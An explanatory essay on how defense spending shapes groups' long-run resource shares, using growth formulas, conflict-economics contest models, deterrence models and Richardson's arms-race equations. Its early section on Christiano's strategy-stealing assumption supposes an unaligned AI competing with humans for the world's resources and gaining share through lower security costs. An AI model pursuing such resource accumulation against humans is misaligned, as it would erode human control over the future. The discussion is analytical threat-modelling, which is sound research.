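# Defense spending and the resource shares of peaceful groups

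## How security spending can change a group's share of resources

Any group that owns something worth taking has to spend part of its income on protecting it. States maintain armies and air defenses, firms hire guards and pay for computer security, and households buy locks. Economists call the resources spent on fighting power "guns" and everything else "butter". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), put world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output.

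A group that must spend more on protection than its neighbors has less left to invest, so it may grow more slowly. Over a long enough period, it could end up with a smaller share of the world's resources even if nobody ever robs it. This possibility particularly interests writers on the long-run future, who want to know whether peaceful groups can keep their share alongside groups that are less peaceful or have less to fear.

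### A world split 99 to 1

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers a case where humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, controls the other 1%. He argues that the humans can expect to keep 99% in the far future if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain long-run influence, a human group of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible enough to serve many ends, because humans do not yet know what they will want from the future, while the AI may have a single fixed aim. The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetric game can sometimes borrow the opponent's winning strategy.

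The arithmetic behind the 99% figure comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each of n players chooses an action, and a rule divides one unit of resources among them based on their actions and possibly on a fact they do not know. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. Taylor proves that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k whatever the unknown fact is, provided it knows the other players' strategy.

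To prove this for k = 100, suppose the majority splits into 99 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each team independently draws its moves from the same probability distribution as the opponent. By symmetry, the 99 teams and the opponent all have the same expected share. The opponent can therefore expect at most a hundredth of the one unit being divided, and the majority gets the rest. The majority's teams never have to coordinate with one another, so the majority does not need to be better organized than its opponent.

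Readers of the post pointed out that this modest guarantee gives the majority only a proportional share, and that even this share increases in steps, so in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half. Taylor also notes that copying an opponent is difficult in practice. How a player gathers resources depends on its position, so it would have to adapt the opponent's conduct to a different position, and she leaves open how to do that.

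When security spending is considered, the argument's weak point is its symmetry condition. Suppose each of the 99 human teams copies the AI's investments exactly and earns the same return, but has to spend a fifth of the proceeds on protection while the AI spends a twentieth, perhaps because human bodies are easier to harm than machines. The teams then keep less than the AI does. A lasting cost of defense that falls mainly on one side would therefore break the argument. Cheap attacks alone would not break it, because if each side can threaten the other at the same low cost, both pay for protection and the game stays symmetric.

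Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, thought the assumption worked better as a goal than as a premise, and that people should try to make it true if that is not too hard and if a proportional share would secure most of what they value. Christiano replied that he had meant it as something to assume when making other arguments, and agreed that the research goal should have its own name.

### The share formula

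A group's share of resources is its resources divided by the total resources of all groups. Its security burden, m, is the fraction of its annual output that it spends on protection against attack, the same measure used in defense statistics. The burden gap is the difference between two groups' security burdens.

Let a group own resources K that yield a return r each year, so that its output is rK. It spends the fraction m of that output on protection and reinvests the remainder. Its resources then grow at the rate

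r(1 − m).

Now take two groups, A and B, that earn the same return. The ratio of A's resources to B's grows at the difference between their growth rates:

r(1 − m_A) − r(1 − m_B) = −r(m_A − m_B).

The ratio thus moves at r times the burden gap, against whichever group has the heavier burden. If the ratio starts at R₀, then after t years it is

R = R₀ × e^(−r(m_A − m_B)t),

and, with only two groups in the world, A's share is R/(1 + R).

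Suppose that A starts with 90% of all resources and a burden of 20%, while B starts with 10% and a burden of 5%. The gap between their burdens is 15 percentage points. At a return of 5% a year, the ratio of A's resources to B's starts at 9 and falls by about 0.75% a year. A's share is still 81% after a century, but 49% after three. At a return of 30% a year, it falls to 49% in only 50 years. The table also shows a gap of 1.4 points for comparison.

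| Burden gap and yearly return | A's share after 50 years | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points, 5% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 49% |
| 15 points, 30% | 49% | 9% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 1.4 points, 5% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% |

Faster growth speeds the erosion because the loss accrues with each doubling of wealth. In the time an economy with no security burden would take to double, a 15-point gap cuts the ratio of A's size to B's by about a tenth. A falls from nine times B's size to equality after about 21 such periods, which take about 290 years at 5% growth and 49 years at 30%.

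Burdens of 20% and 5% are high for military budgets. SIPRI gives 3.1% of output for the United States in 2025, an estimated 1.7% for China and 1.4% for Japan. The 1.4-point gap in the table is the difference between the United States and China. At a 5% return, a gap of that size would take about three thousand years to bring a 90–10 split to equality. Wartime burdens can be much higher. Russia spent an estimated 7.5% of its output on its military and Ukraine, the country under attack, an estimated 40%, a gap of more than 32 points. In the example, the side with the heavier burden therefore permanently spends a share somewhere between present-day peacetime and wartime levels. Military budgets also leave out much private protection, such as guards and computer security, so the full burden is higher than these figures.

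The formula assumes that spending on protection displaces investment. A group that pays for its army by consuming less, and reinvests as much as before, does not lose any growth. The result also depends heavily on whether spending is measured as a share of yearly output or of accumulated wealth. If the two groups spent 20% and 5% of their accumulated wealth each year, the ratio would fall at the full 15% a year and halve in under five years.

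A constant return r is the strongest assumption. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) explains why it fits the present economy badly. Machines still need workers, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the last, and growth in the richest countries comes mainly from labor-saving technology. In such an economy, a lower rate of saving does not permanently lower the growth rate. A country with a heavier security burden would end up somewhat poorer than its neighbor and then grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all the work, capital can grow without needing more workers. A country that saves less then grows more slowly for as long as it does so, and the effects of a difference in security burden compound without limit. Trammell and Patel also expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which makes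 the 30% row of the table the more relevant one for that case.

The outcome can reverse if growth depends on size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers economies that grow faster the larger they are, because AI lets them turn output into more labor and labor into more output. In his simplest version, without trade or the spread of technology, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. In that version, the two burdens multiply A's 90 by 0.80 and B's 10 by 0.95, so A's growth rate is proportional to 72 and B's to 9.5. A gains share despite its heavier burden, and would start losing it only if its burden exceeded about 89%. Davidson thinks that trade and copying would do much to limit such a lead, and that a country would probably have to work hard to block the spread of its technology to outgrow everyone else. The share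 formula suits a world in which technology spreads and returns are similar everywhere.

### Equal burdens, unequal burdens and seizure

Insecurity can make a group worse off in several ways, only some of which change its share of resources. Discussions of defense spending often conflate these different effects.

If both groups carry a burden of 20%, each grows at 4% a year instead of 5%. After a century, each has only 37% of what it would have had without the threat, but the split is still 90 to 10. Davidson gives the example of an economy eight times the size of another, which stays eight times as large as long as both grow at the same exponential rate. A costly arms race is therefore not, by itself, evidence that peaceful groups are losing their share of resources.

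Unequal security burdens shift shares slowly at first, but the shift accumulates for as long as the gap lasts. A group can lose share even as it grows richer. In the example with a 5% return, A is about 160,000 times as wealthy after three centuries as it was at the start, but its share of the world's resources has fallen from nine tenths to just under half.

Losing a unit of output to theft lowers a group's share more than spending it on protection. Suppose the world holds 100 units, 90 of which belong to A. If A spends one extra unit on protection, it has 89 of the remaining 99 units, and its share falls to 89.9%. If B takes that unit instead, A has 89 of 100, and its share falls to 89%. At this starting point, theft lowers A's share about ten times as much as spending does, because B's holdings rise as A's fall. Destroying a unit without taking it has the same effect on shares as spending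 it, because nobody else gains the unit.

Whether a falling share of resources harms a group depends partly on how hard it is to attack. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose resources to competitors until it dies out, or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Unequal security burdens lead to the second outcome, though Bostrom doubts that such a group could hold off its competitors forever. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists a strong advantage for defenders among the conditions that would let communities ignore competitive pressure, along with world government and close coordination among states. With such an advantage, a group with a tenth of the world's wealth can be as safe as it was with half,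 whereas a group that loses part of its share when defense is weak may go on to lose the rest.

### Who gains from the burden gap

In the growth formula, the attacker does not necessarily gain what the defender loses. An attacker that spends all its resources on weapons and takes nothing has nothing to invest, so it does not grow, and its share shrinks faster than any other group's.

Suppose three groups each earn a return of 5%. A defender starts with 80% of all resources and a burden of 20%. A bystander that faces little threat starts with 10% and a burden of 5%. An attacker holds the remaining 10%, spends all its output on threatening the defender, and never takes anything. After a century the defender has 79%, the bystander 21%, and the attacker about 0.2%. The bystander's share has doubled, while the defender's has hardly changed, but only because the attacker's has collapsed. The defender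 started out eight times as large as the bystander and is now less than four times as large.

The attacker benefits if its attacks bring in output, or if threatening others takes so little of its own output that it can invest nearly as much as a bystander. For example, a group might spend a hundredth of its output on attack and force a rival to spend a fifth of its output on defense, which leaves the attacker a larger fraction of its output to invest. Any group with low security spending has the same advantage, whether or not it is hostile. An unaligned AI could therefore gain on humans without attacking anyone, if human criminals or rival states kept human defense spending high.

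### Losses that happen once and losses that compound

Christiano considers a difference between humans and AI that resembles a burden gap. Humans care about both the present and the distant future, while an AI may care only about the distant future. He suggests counting only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term, and concludes that the AI may get a one-time advantage that does not change the basic dynamics. Suppose humans hold 99 of 100 units of resources and the AI holds 1, but humans devote only a tenth of theirs to the long run. Their long-run fund is then 9.9 units against the AI's 1, so their share of long-run influence falls once, from 99% to 91%. It stays there because the fund can grow as fast as the AI's resources.

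The conclusion assumes that the tenth is a fund set aside at the start. If humans instead reinvest a tenth of each year's income while the AI reinvests all of its own, their reinvestment rates differ by 90 percentage points every year, and at a 5% return the AI catches up after about a century. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, people who persistently save more than others would pull ever further ahead. Wei Dai was also unsure that the advantage would come only once, and added that even a single drop in share could forfeit much of the value of the future.

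In his earlier essay *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that patient investors eventually accumulate most of the wealth. Impatient humans spend their money, and the patient ones who remain save as much as any AI. On this account, the loss from impatience eventually stops. The loss from a security burden does not, because even the most patient investor has to pay for protection every year and cannot save that money. A lasting gap in security burdens is therefore a more serious threat to strategy-stealing than impatience is.

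Forecasts of compounding wealth tend to leave out the cost of security. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the unstated premises their forecast needs, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that private property claims hold indefinitely at unlimited scale. Someone has to enforce those claims, and the cost of enforcement is part of the security burden.

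Opinions differ on whether a burden gap will open and whether it would last. One view is that deterring low-cost attacks is a permanent expense, and peaceful groups fall behind for as long as they pay it. A more hopeful view is that the burden levels off and falls equally on rivals, so everyone is poorer but shares do not change. A third view is that strong offense lets one side win, which ends the rivalry and the expense. Which view is right depends partly on four disputed points: whether military spending slows a country's growth, whether cheap drones force a large defense bill on their targets, whether AI makes adequate defense (enough protection that attacking is not worthwhile, or that the losses stay tolerable) cheaper or more expensive, and which groups must pay more than others for the same safety. All of this assumes some account of how much a group needs to arm.

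## How much to arm when output can be taken

The share formula took each group's security burden as given. In models that explain the size of that burden, two groups each divide their resources between arms and goods to consume, knowing that the other may use its arms to take those goods.

Economists were late to study how groups choose between producing and arming. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) quotes Vilfredo Pareto's 1906 remark that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating what others have produced. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007) credits the first formal model of the choice to Trygve Haavelmo, in 1954. Haavelmo, an econometrician, thought appropriation mattered for economic development, but his work on it had no discernible influence. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman revived the idea in the late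 1980s and early 1990s, and Stergios Skaperdas published a more general version in 1992. The model below is close to the one in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2021), where force can take only part of what a group produces.

### Two groups and a common pool

Groups 1 and 2 begin a year with resources R₁ and R₂, such as labor and machines. Each unit of resources makes either one unit of arms or one unit of output. If group 1 puts G₁ units into arms, it produces R₁ − G₁ units of output, and its security burden is G₁/R₁.

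The contestable fraction, θ, is the share of total output that can be taken from its producer by force. Each group keeps the fraction 1 − θ of what it produces, and the rest goes into a common pool that the two groups divide by force.

The division follows a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning, or its part of the prize, from the two sides' arms. In the simplest version, group 1's part of the pool is

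p₁ = G₁/(G₁ + G₂).

A group with two thirds of the arms thus gets two thirds of the pool, or has a two-thirds chance of taking all of it. The two readings are equivalent for groups that care only about their average result. Gordon Tullock introduced this form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, such as lobbying for a government favor. It is convenient, but it is uncertain how well it fits real wars. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate a contest success function from data.

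Write T for the two groups' combined resources, R₁ + R₂. Group 1 ends the year with its safe output plus its part of the pool:

(1 − θ)(R₁ − G₁) + θ × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (T − G₁ − G₂).

It chooses G₁ to make this as large as possible, taking G₂ as fixed. One more unit of arms raises its part of the pool by G₂/(G₁ + G₂)². That unit also costs it one unit of output, of which it would have kept the safe fraction and its part of the contestable fraction. Group 1 stops arming when the gain equals the cost:

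θ × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² × (T − G₁ − G₂) = 1 − θ + θ × G₁/(G₁ + G₂).

This simplifies to

θ × G₂ × T = (G₁ + G₂)².

Group 2 faces the same condition with G₁ in place of G₂, so the two groups must hold equal arms, and each holds θT/4. If they also have equal resources R, then T = 2R and the security burden is

G/R = θ/2.

Each group spends half its resources on arms when force can take all output, and 5% when force can take a tenth of it. The share never exceeds half because resources spent on arms don't produce output, so arming leaves less to win.

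Neither group gains from the spending, because the pool is divided equally whenever their arms are equal. Both would be richer if both halved their arsenals, but each would then gain by rearming, so an agreement to disarm needs something outside this model to sustain it.

The formula can also be used to make a rough estimate of θ, the share of output at risk, from military spending. World military spending of 2.5% of output corresponds to a θ of 5%, and Ukraine's estimated 40% to a θ of 80%. These conversions ignore alliances and treat the military budget as the whole burden. Insecurity also causes losses beyond spending on arms. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate by Blomberg and Hess that the direct and indirect losses from conflict equal 8% of a country's consumption on average, and about half in many low-income countries.

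### When small advantages matter more

In some contests a slightly stronger side gets only slightly more, while in others it gets nearly everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, represents the difference with an exponent, written here as d for decisiveness:

p₁ = G₁^d/(G₁^d + G₂^d).

If group 1 has twice as many arms as group 2, it gets 59% of the pool when d is one half, 67% when d is 1, and 80% when d is 2. As d grows without limit, the larger force always wins. One derivation that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe treats each side's performance in battle as its arms multiplied by a random error. A higher d then means luck matters less.

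For two equal groups, the same steps as before give

G/R = θd/(θd + 2 − θ),

which reduces to θ/2 when d is 1. The table shows the resulting burdens.

| Contestable fraction θ | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Groups spend more on arms when the contest is more decisive, because a small lead then wins more of the pool. When the two sides are equally armed, a group that adds 1% to its arms gains 0.25 percentage points of the pool if d is 1, and 0.5 points if d is 2. Both groups therefore arm more, and neither gets ahead.

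The formula holds only while d is at most (2 − θ)/(1 − θ), which is about 2.1 when θ is 0.1. Above that, a group does better to drop its arms and give up its contestable output than to match its rival. But once one side has disarmed, the other needs hardly any arms, and the first then gains by rearming, so no pair of arms levels is stable. The problem doesn't arise when d is at most 1, which Skaperdas and Vaidya note is the usual assumption in economics.

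### The paradox of power

Now let the groups start unequal, with 70 and 30 units of resources, and let θ and d both equal 1. The best level of arms depends on the total T, not on who owns it, so each group still arms with a quarter of 100, or 25 units. The richer group produces 45 units, nine tenths of the output, and the poorer group produces 5. All 50 go into the pool, and since the groups have equal arms, each takes half, or 25.

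This result takes its name from Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991). Poorer contenders in a power struggle often improve their relative position, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. They do so because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their effort into fighting. In the example, one more unit of arms brings each group the same gain and reduces each group's output by the same amount, so both choose the same quantity of arms. That quantity takes 36% of the richer group's resources and 83% of the poorer group's.

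With a split of 90 and 10, the poorer group would like 25 units of arms but has only 10 units in total, so it spends them all on arms and produces nothing. The richer group's best reply is √(10 × 100) − 10, or 21.6 units of arms. It produces the remaining 68.4, and the poorer group takes 32% of that. The poorer group ends with 21.6 units, more than twice what it started with, while the richer group falls from 90 to 46.8.

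| Starting resources | θ | Arms | Security burdens | Each ends with | Richer group's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 36% and 83% | 25 and 25 | 50% |
| 90 and 10 | 1 | 21.6 and 10 | 24% and 100% | 46.8 and 21.6 | 68% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.8% and 25% | 83.5 and 11.5 | 88% |

In every row the richer group has the lighter security burden, which by the share formula alone should raise its share. In the last row, its lighter burden alone would raise the richer group's share from 90% to 92%. But that group puts 8.75 units into the pool and gets 4.75 back, and the loss of four units more than cancels the gain. A low military budget is therefore poor evidence that a group is keeping its share of resources, unless its output is also safe. Tribute or forced concessions would have the same effect as losing output in battle.

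Hirshleifer's original model was somewhat more complex. In *The Paradox of Power*, Heley (2022) reconstructs its equations, with all income going into the common pool and a further parameter setting how much the two groups' work complements each other. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power in the laboratory and found support for it.

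Being good at production can hurt a group in the same way. Garfinkel and Skaperdas let the two groups differ in how much output they produce per unit of resources. Suppose each has 50 units of resources, all output is contestable, and group 1 is four times as productive as group 2. Group 1 gives up four units of output for each unit of arms, while group 2 gives up only one. Under their formulas, group 1 chooses 20.8 units of arms and group 2 chooses 41.7. Group 1 produces about 117 of the 125 units of output but ends up with a third of the total. They think this helps explain why, for much of history, the best-rewarded people were specialists in violence, such as kings and knights, or those who commanded them.

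### When the richer group holds its ground

The paradox weakens quickly as output becomes safer. As long as both groups have enough resources for the arms they want and d is 1, the richer group's lead over an even split is multiplied by (1 − θ)/(1 − θ/2). When θ is 0.1, this factor is about 0.95, so a 90% share, 40 points above half, falls to about 88%. When θ is 0.01, the same share falls by about 0.2 points.

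Garfinkel and Syropoulos prove that making output more secure always benefits the richer side, but it can harm the poorer one. In the 90–10 example, cutting θ from 1 to 0.1 raises the richer group from 46.8 units to 83.5 and lowers the poorer group from 21.6 to 11.5. The poorer group has less to arm for and saves most of its resources, but it can take much less of its rival's output. The two groups may therefore disagree about making property safer, even though doing so would raise their combined total from 68 units to 95.

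High decisiveness can reverse the paradox. The poorer group in the 90–10 example can field at most 10 units of arms, and a higher d makes that shortage matter more. With full insecurity, the richer group's final share is 68% if d is 1, 83% if d is 2, just under its original 90% if d is 3, and 93% if d is 4. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that the richer side gains only when conflict is decisive enough. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), he adds that a world without a central authority lasts only if decisiveness is low and incomes stay above what the contestants need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy.

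Exact equality between rich and poor also depends on the example's assumptions that the two groups' outputs simply add together and that neither group minds risk. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that if either assumption fails, the group with more resources buys more arms and has the better chance of winning. The poorer group may still improve on its starting position, but it won't necessarily catch up.

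The results change again when the prize is something neither side produced, such as an oil field. In *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, two nations fight over a prize of fixed value. If their arms are equally effective, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on arms and expects a net gain of another quarter, however unequal their wealth. A nation with resources worth 100 times the prize therefore spends only 0.25% of them on arms. If the prize is worth more than four times what either nation owns, both spend everything they have on arms, and the paradox disappears because their net gains are proportional to their resources.

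### Attack and defense

The basic model assumes that a unit of arms is as effective at guarding its owner's output as at taking someone else's. Real weapons differ in how well they do each. The offense-defense balance describes this difference by comparing how much an attacker must spend with how much the defender must spend to stop the attack.

To bring the balance into the model, let each group's contestable output be a separate prize, and count each unit of arms as λ units when it defends. With arms G₁ and G₂, group 1 keeps the fraction λG₁/(λG₁ + G₂) of its own contestable output and takes the fraction G₁/(G₁ + λG₂) of the other group's. For equal groups, the burden becomes

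G/R = a/(a + 1 − θ/(1 + λ)), where a = 2θλ/(1 + λ)².

If all output is contestable, a fourfold advantage for defense cuts the burden from 50% to 29%, and a fourfold advantage for attack raises it to 62%. But if only a tenth of output is contestable, a fourfold advantage for either defense or attack lowers the burden from 5% to a little over 3%.

When attackers usually win, one more unit of arms does little to change the outcome, which is a reason to arm less. But a group that loses most of its output also has less reason to produce, which makes arms more attractive by comparison. With a fourfold advantage for attack, the second effect is stronger only if θ is above 0.75. Easier attacks therefore do not necessarily lead to larger arsenals. In this model, they raise the burden more reliably if they also expose output that used to be safe, which raises θ.

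An advantage that helps one group in both attack and defense has a different effect. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent it with a weight on each side's arms and give superior technology and favorable geography as possible causes. If two equal groups face full insecurity with a d of 1, and one group's arms count four times as much as the other's, together they still spend half their resources on arms. But the weaker group spends 67% of its resources and the favored group 33%, and the weaker group gets only a third of the output. Because the weaker group spends more on arms and loses more output, both the burden gap and the seizures lower its share.

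### Destruction, bargaining and unarmed peace

The basic model ignores the destruction that war causes. If fighting destroys the same fraction of all output, everyone is poorer but arms just as much, because the gain from arming and the output given up to arm shrink in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Syropoulos consider the case in which contested output suffers more than secure output. Fighting over the pool is then less rewarding, so groups arm as if θ were lower. Suppose half of output is contestable and fighting destroys half of that. The burden falls from 25% to 17%, but each group ends the year with 62.5% of its starting resources, compared with 75% if fighting destroyed nothing.

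The destruction war causes gives both sides a reason to settle. But settling does not necessarily reduce arming, because each side's arms determine what it can demand. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if the two sides divide output according to their chances of winning a war, they arm exactly as much as they would for the war itself. They arm less if each side instead gets what it would expect from war plus half of the output saved by settling, because part of the division then no longer depends on arms. If war would destroy half of all output, equal groups under full insecurity spend a third of their resources on arms with this second rule, instead of half.

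Bargaining can also increase arming. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) let the damage from fighting depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. In their baseline model, equal sides put more into arms to guard a settlement than they would to fight, and so produce fewer consumer goods. A long peace between armed rivals can therefore carry a military burden as heavy as that of war, or heavier.

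The contest success function itself rules out a peace in which nobody arms, unless something else makes attack unattractive. If the other side has no arms at all, the smallest force takes the entire pool. Hirshleifer regarded this as a crucial flaw, since countries do sometimes live in peace or submit without a fight. His alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio:

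p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁))),

where a larger k makes the contest more decisive. An unarmed side can now expect to keep something. In his example, the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04. Starting from no arms on either side, the first unit raises its owner's part by one percentage point, which is worth exactly what the unit cost, and further units bring less. Neither side gains by arming. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with places of refuge, poor information or a victor who tires, and the ratio version suited open battlefields where both sides can see what they are doing.

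Garfinkel and Syropoulos keep the ratio version and show that destruction alone can make unarmed peace stable. If war ruins 70% of contested output, neither side wants to attack an unarmed neighbor as long as each owns at least 30% of total resources. A 90–10 split fails this condition because the poorer group would gain more from a raid than it would lose. The richer group could sometimes secure peace by giving away some of its resources in advance. If war destroys nothing, no division of resources makes unarmed peace stable. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count that found 26 of 196 countries have no army, though seven of the 26 rely on a treaty with another country for protection.

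These results concern a single year, and conflict can be milder or more severe when groups also consider the future. Groups that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to limit their arms by threatening to retaliate. But a victory may also weaken a rival for good, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that groups that care enough about the future may then fight even when settling would be better for both in the short run. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, study contests in which the winner gains an advantage in the next round, for instance by taking control of the army and police. One-period models usually imply that fighting is fiercest between equals, but when such an advantage is at stake, fighting may intensify as the sides become more unequal, and a lopsided struggle can last a long time.

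## The view that deterring cheap attackers is a permanent expense

*International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* compares war with settlement between two states that claim the same resource. War is destructive and prevents trade, but a state that wins outright no longer needs to arm. If the states settle instead, they avoid the destruction and can trade, but both must keep arming. The burden of θ/2 in the one-year model of equal groups would recur every year.

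The view that peaceful groups fall behind rests on two claims: that they must keep spending to deter attackers, and that this spending rises as attack gets cheaper. Both claims have good theoretical support. It is less clear that the spending reduces peaceful groups' share of resources.

### Why deterrence raises its own price

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, the political scientist James Fearon (2018) considers two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can be used to take territory, but they also influence how the states resolve other disputes. The states can save money by limiting their military competition over those disputes, but only until further cuts would make an attack worthwhile. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint, and it restricts how far even states that cooperate well can disarm.

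When a state acquires the minimum level of arms needed to deter an attack, it also raises that minimum. A state that arms to deter its neighbor has less left to enjoy in peace, and so less to lose by going to war. The neighbor then needs more arms to deter it. Those arms also make peace less valuable to the neighbor, so the first state must arm further. In the usual account of the security dilemma, states that only want to keep what they have arm because they are unsure whether others want more, but the feedback Fearon describes can arise without that uncertainty.

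A simplified example with numbers shows the size of the effect. Two states each produce 100 units a year and pay for A units of arms each year. Either can secretly prepare B extra units and attack. Under the simplest contest success function, the attacker's chance of winning is (A + B)/(2A + B). The winner collects 140 units a year from then on, because war destroys 60 of the combined 200, and no longer needs arms. The loser gets nothing. If both states care mainly about the long run, they can ignore the one-time cost of the extra arms, and peace holds when

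100 − A ≥ 140 × (A + B)/(2A + B).

The left side is the yearly value of peace, and the right side is the average yearly value of attacking.

Let B be 8. If arms cost nothing, peace would be worth 100, and 5.3 units of arms on each side would deter attack. But paying for 5.3 units lowers the value of peace to 94.7, and at that value each state needs 7.4 units to deter the other. Paying for 7.4 units lowers the value to 92.6, which raises the requirement to 8.4. The increases shrink at each step, and the requirement settles at 10 units, where peace and attack are each worth 90 a year.

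| Extra arms an attacker can prepare (B) | Arms needed if they cost nothing | Arms needed once their cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 8.4 | 5.6 | no amount is enough |

Since each state produces 100 units, the last column is also its security burden in percent. When attack is cheaper, the same money buys a larger B, and the burden rises faster than B. Raising B from 5 to 8 more than doubles it. A richer prize has a similar effect. With B at 5, raising the winner's income from 140 to 150 also takes the burden from 4.3% to 10%.

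When B is above about 8.3, more arms reduce the value of peace by more than they reduce the value of attacking, so no level of arms keeps the peace. War need not be the worst result for the two states. Trager (2024) extends Fearon's model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and argues that a larger offensive advantage can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

### What a state gives up to deter

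Robert Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, had already studied two states that must continually divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake. He identified conditions under which neither ever attacks. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, attribute this peace to the order of moves. Powell's states take turns, so each chooses how much to arm knowing that the other can respond before it can adjust again. Each therefore arms just enough to deter its rival, since arming less would invite attack and arming more would gain it nothing.

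In Powell's model, arms do not carry over from one period to the next. In *Arming and Arms Races*, an earlier draft on the same subject, Fearon (2011) compares choosing how much to arm to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year. To keep deterring attacks, the state has to pay for soldiers again the next year, even though no one attacked.

Powell's steady peace depends on the states taking turns. In Jackson and Morelli's model, they choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to fight. Two countries cannot stay at peace with matched arms, because war is costly and either could therefore trim its budget slightly without provoking an attack. When the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, countries vary their arms unpredictably among low levels that sometimes get them attacked, high levels at which they sometimes attack, and middle levels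 that deter heavily armed countries. Peace can last a long time, but war eventually breaks out.

More effective or cheaper arms make war less likely in this model, because more countries choose levels of arms that offset each other. But such arms can also raise military spending, so people are not necessarily better off. When war is cheap enough, even evenly matched countries fight to avoid the future cost of arming.

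### Weapons that last

Some military spending buys equipment that lasts for decades. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon lets weapons accumulate and never wear out. Each state can add one unit per period, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least q times as many units as the defender. Equal states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other adds none. That happens at the smallest whole number of units above

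1/(q − 1).

If an attacker needs three times the defender's force to win, each state has reason to build only one unit. If it needs 1.5 times, each builds three, and if it needs 1.1 times, each builds 11. Both then stop building, and the expense ends. They keep building indefinitely only if q, the ratio of forces the attacker needs, falls to 1, so that an equal force is enough to win. Fearon adds that if the build-up would cost too much, the states fight at the outset instead.

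Deterrence is thus a permanent expense only if attack is extremely easy or weapons need upkeep, as real weapons do. If a unit costs 1% of a year's output and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, maintaining one unit costs 0.1% of output a year and maintaining 11 costs 1.1%. If an attacker needed only a 1% advantage, each state would hold 101 units and spend 10.1% of output a year on upkeep. Most of the increase in upkeep comes as the advantage an attacker needs approaches zero.

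### Richardson's arms-race equations

Long before these models, Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, described arms races with two equations. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms, and l measures the reverse. Fatigue, represented by a and b, is the restraint that a country's own military costs place on further arming. The constants g and h represent standing grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of what its rival does. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a 1938 letter to *Nature*, Richardson allowed the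 grievances to be negative and redefined x as threats minus cooperation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation.

If the two countries have the same constants and k is less than a, each country's spending settles where the right-hand side is zero, at

g/(a − k).

If g is 0.5 percentage points of output a year, a is 0.2 and k is 0.1, the security burden settles at 0.5/(0.2 − 0.1), or 5% of output. Raising k to 0.15 doubles the burden to 10%, and at 0.19 it would be 50%. When k equals a, reaction and fatigue cancel, and the burden rises by half a point every year without limit. If k is larger than a, the burden grows exponentially until the country can no longer afford it or the rivals go to war.

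With k at 0.15, the burden takes about 14 years to move halfway to its final level, so a country that starts at 5% and is heading for 10% would reach 7.5% in that time. A few years of stable budgets after a change in technology would not show that the burden had settled.

If cheaper attack means that each unit of a rival's arms takes more defense to counter, k rises in Richardson's equations. The expense is permanent only if the grievance is too. If g is zero and k is less than a, both burdens decline toward zero, whatever their starting levels. The model also leaves out the decision whether to attack. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

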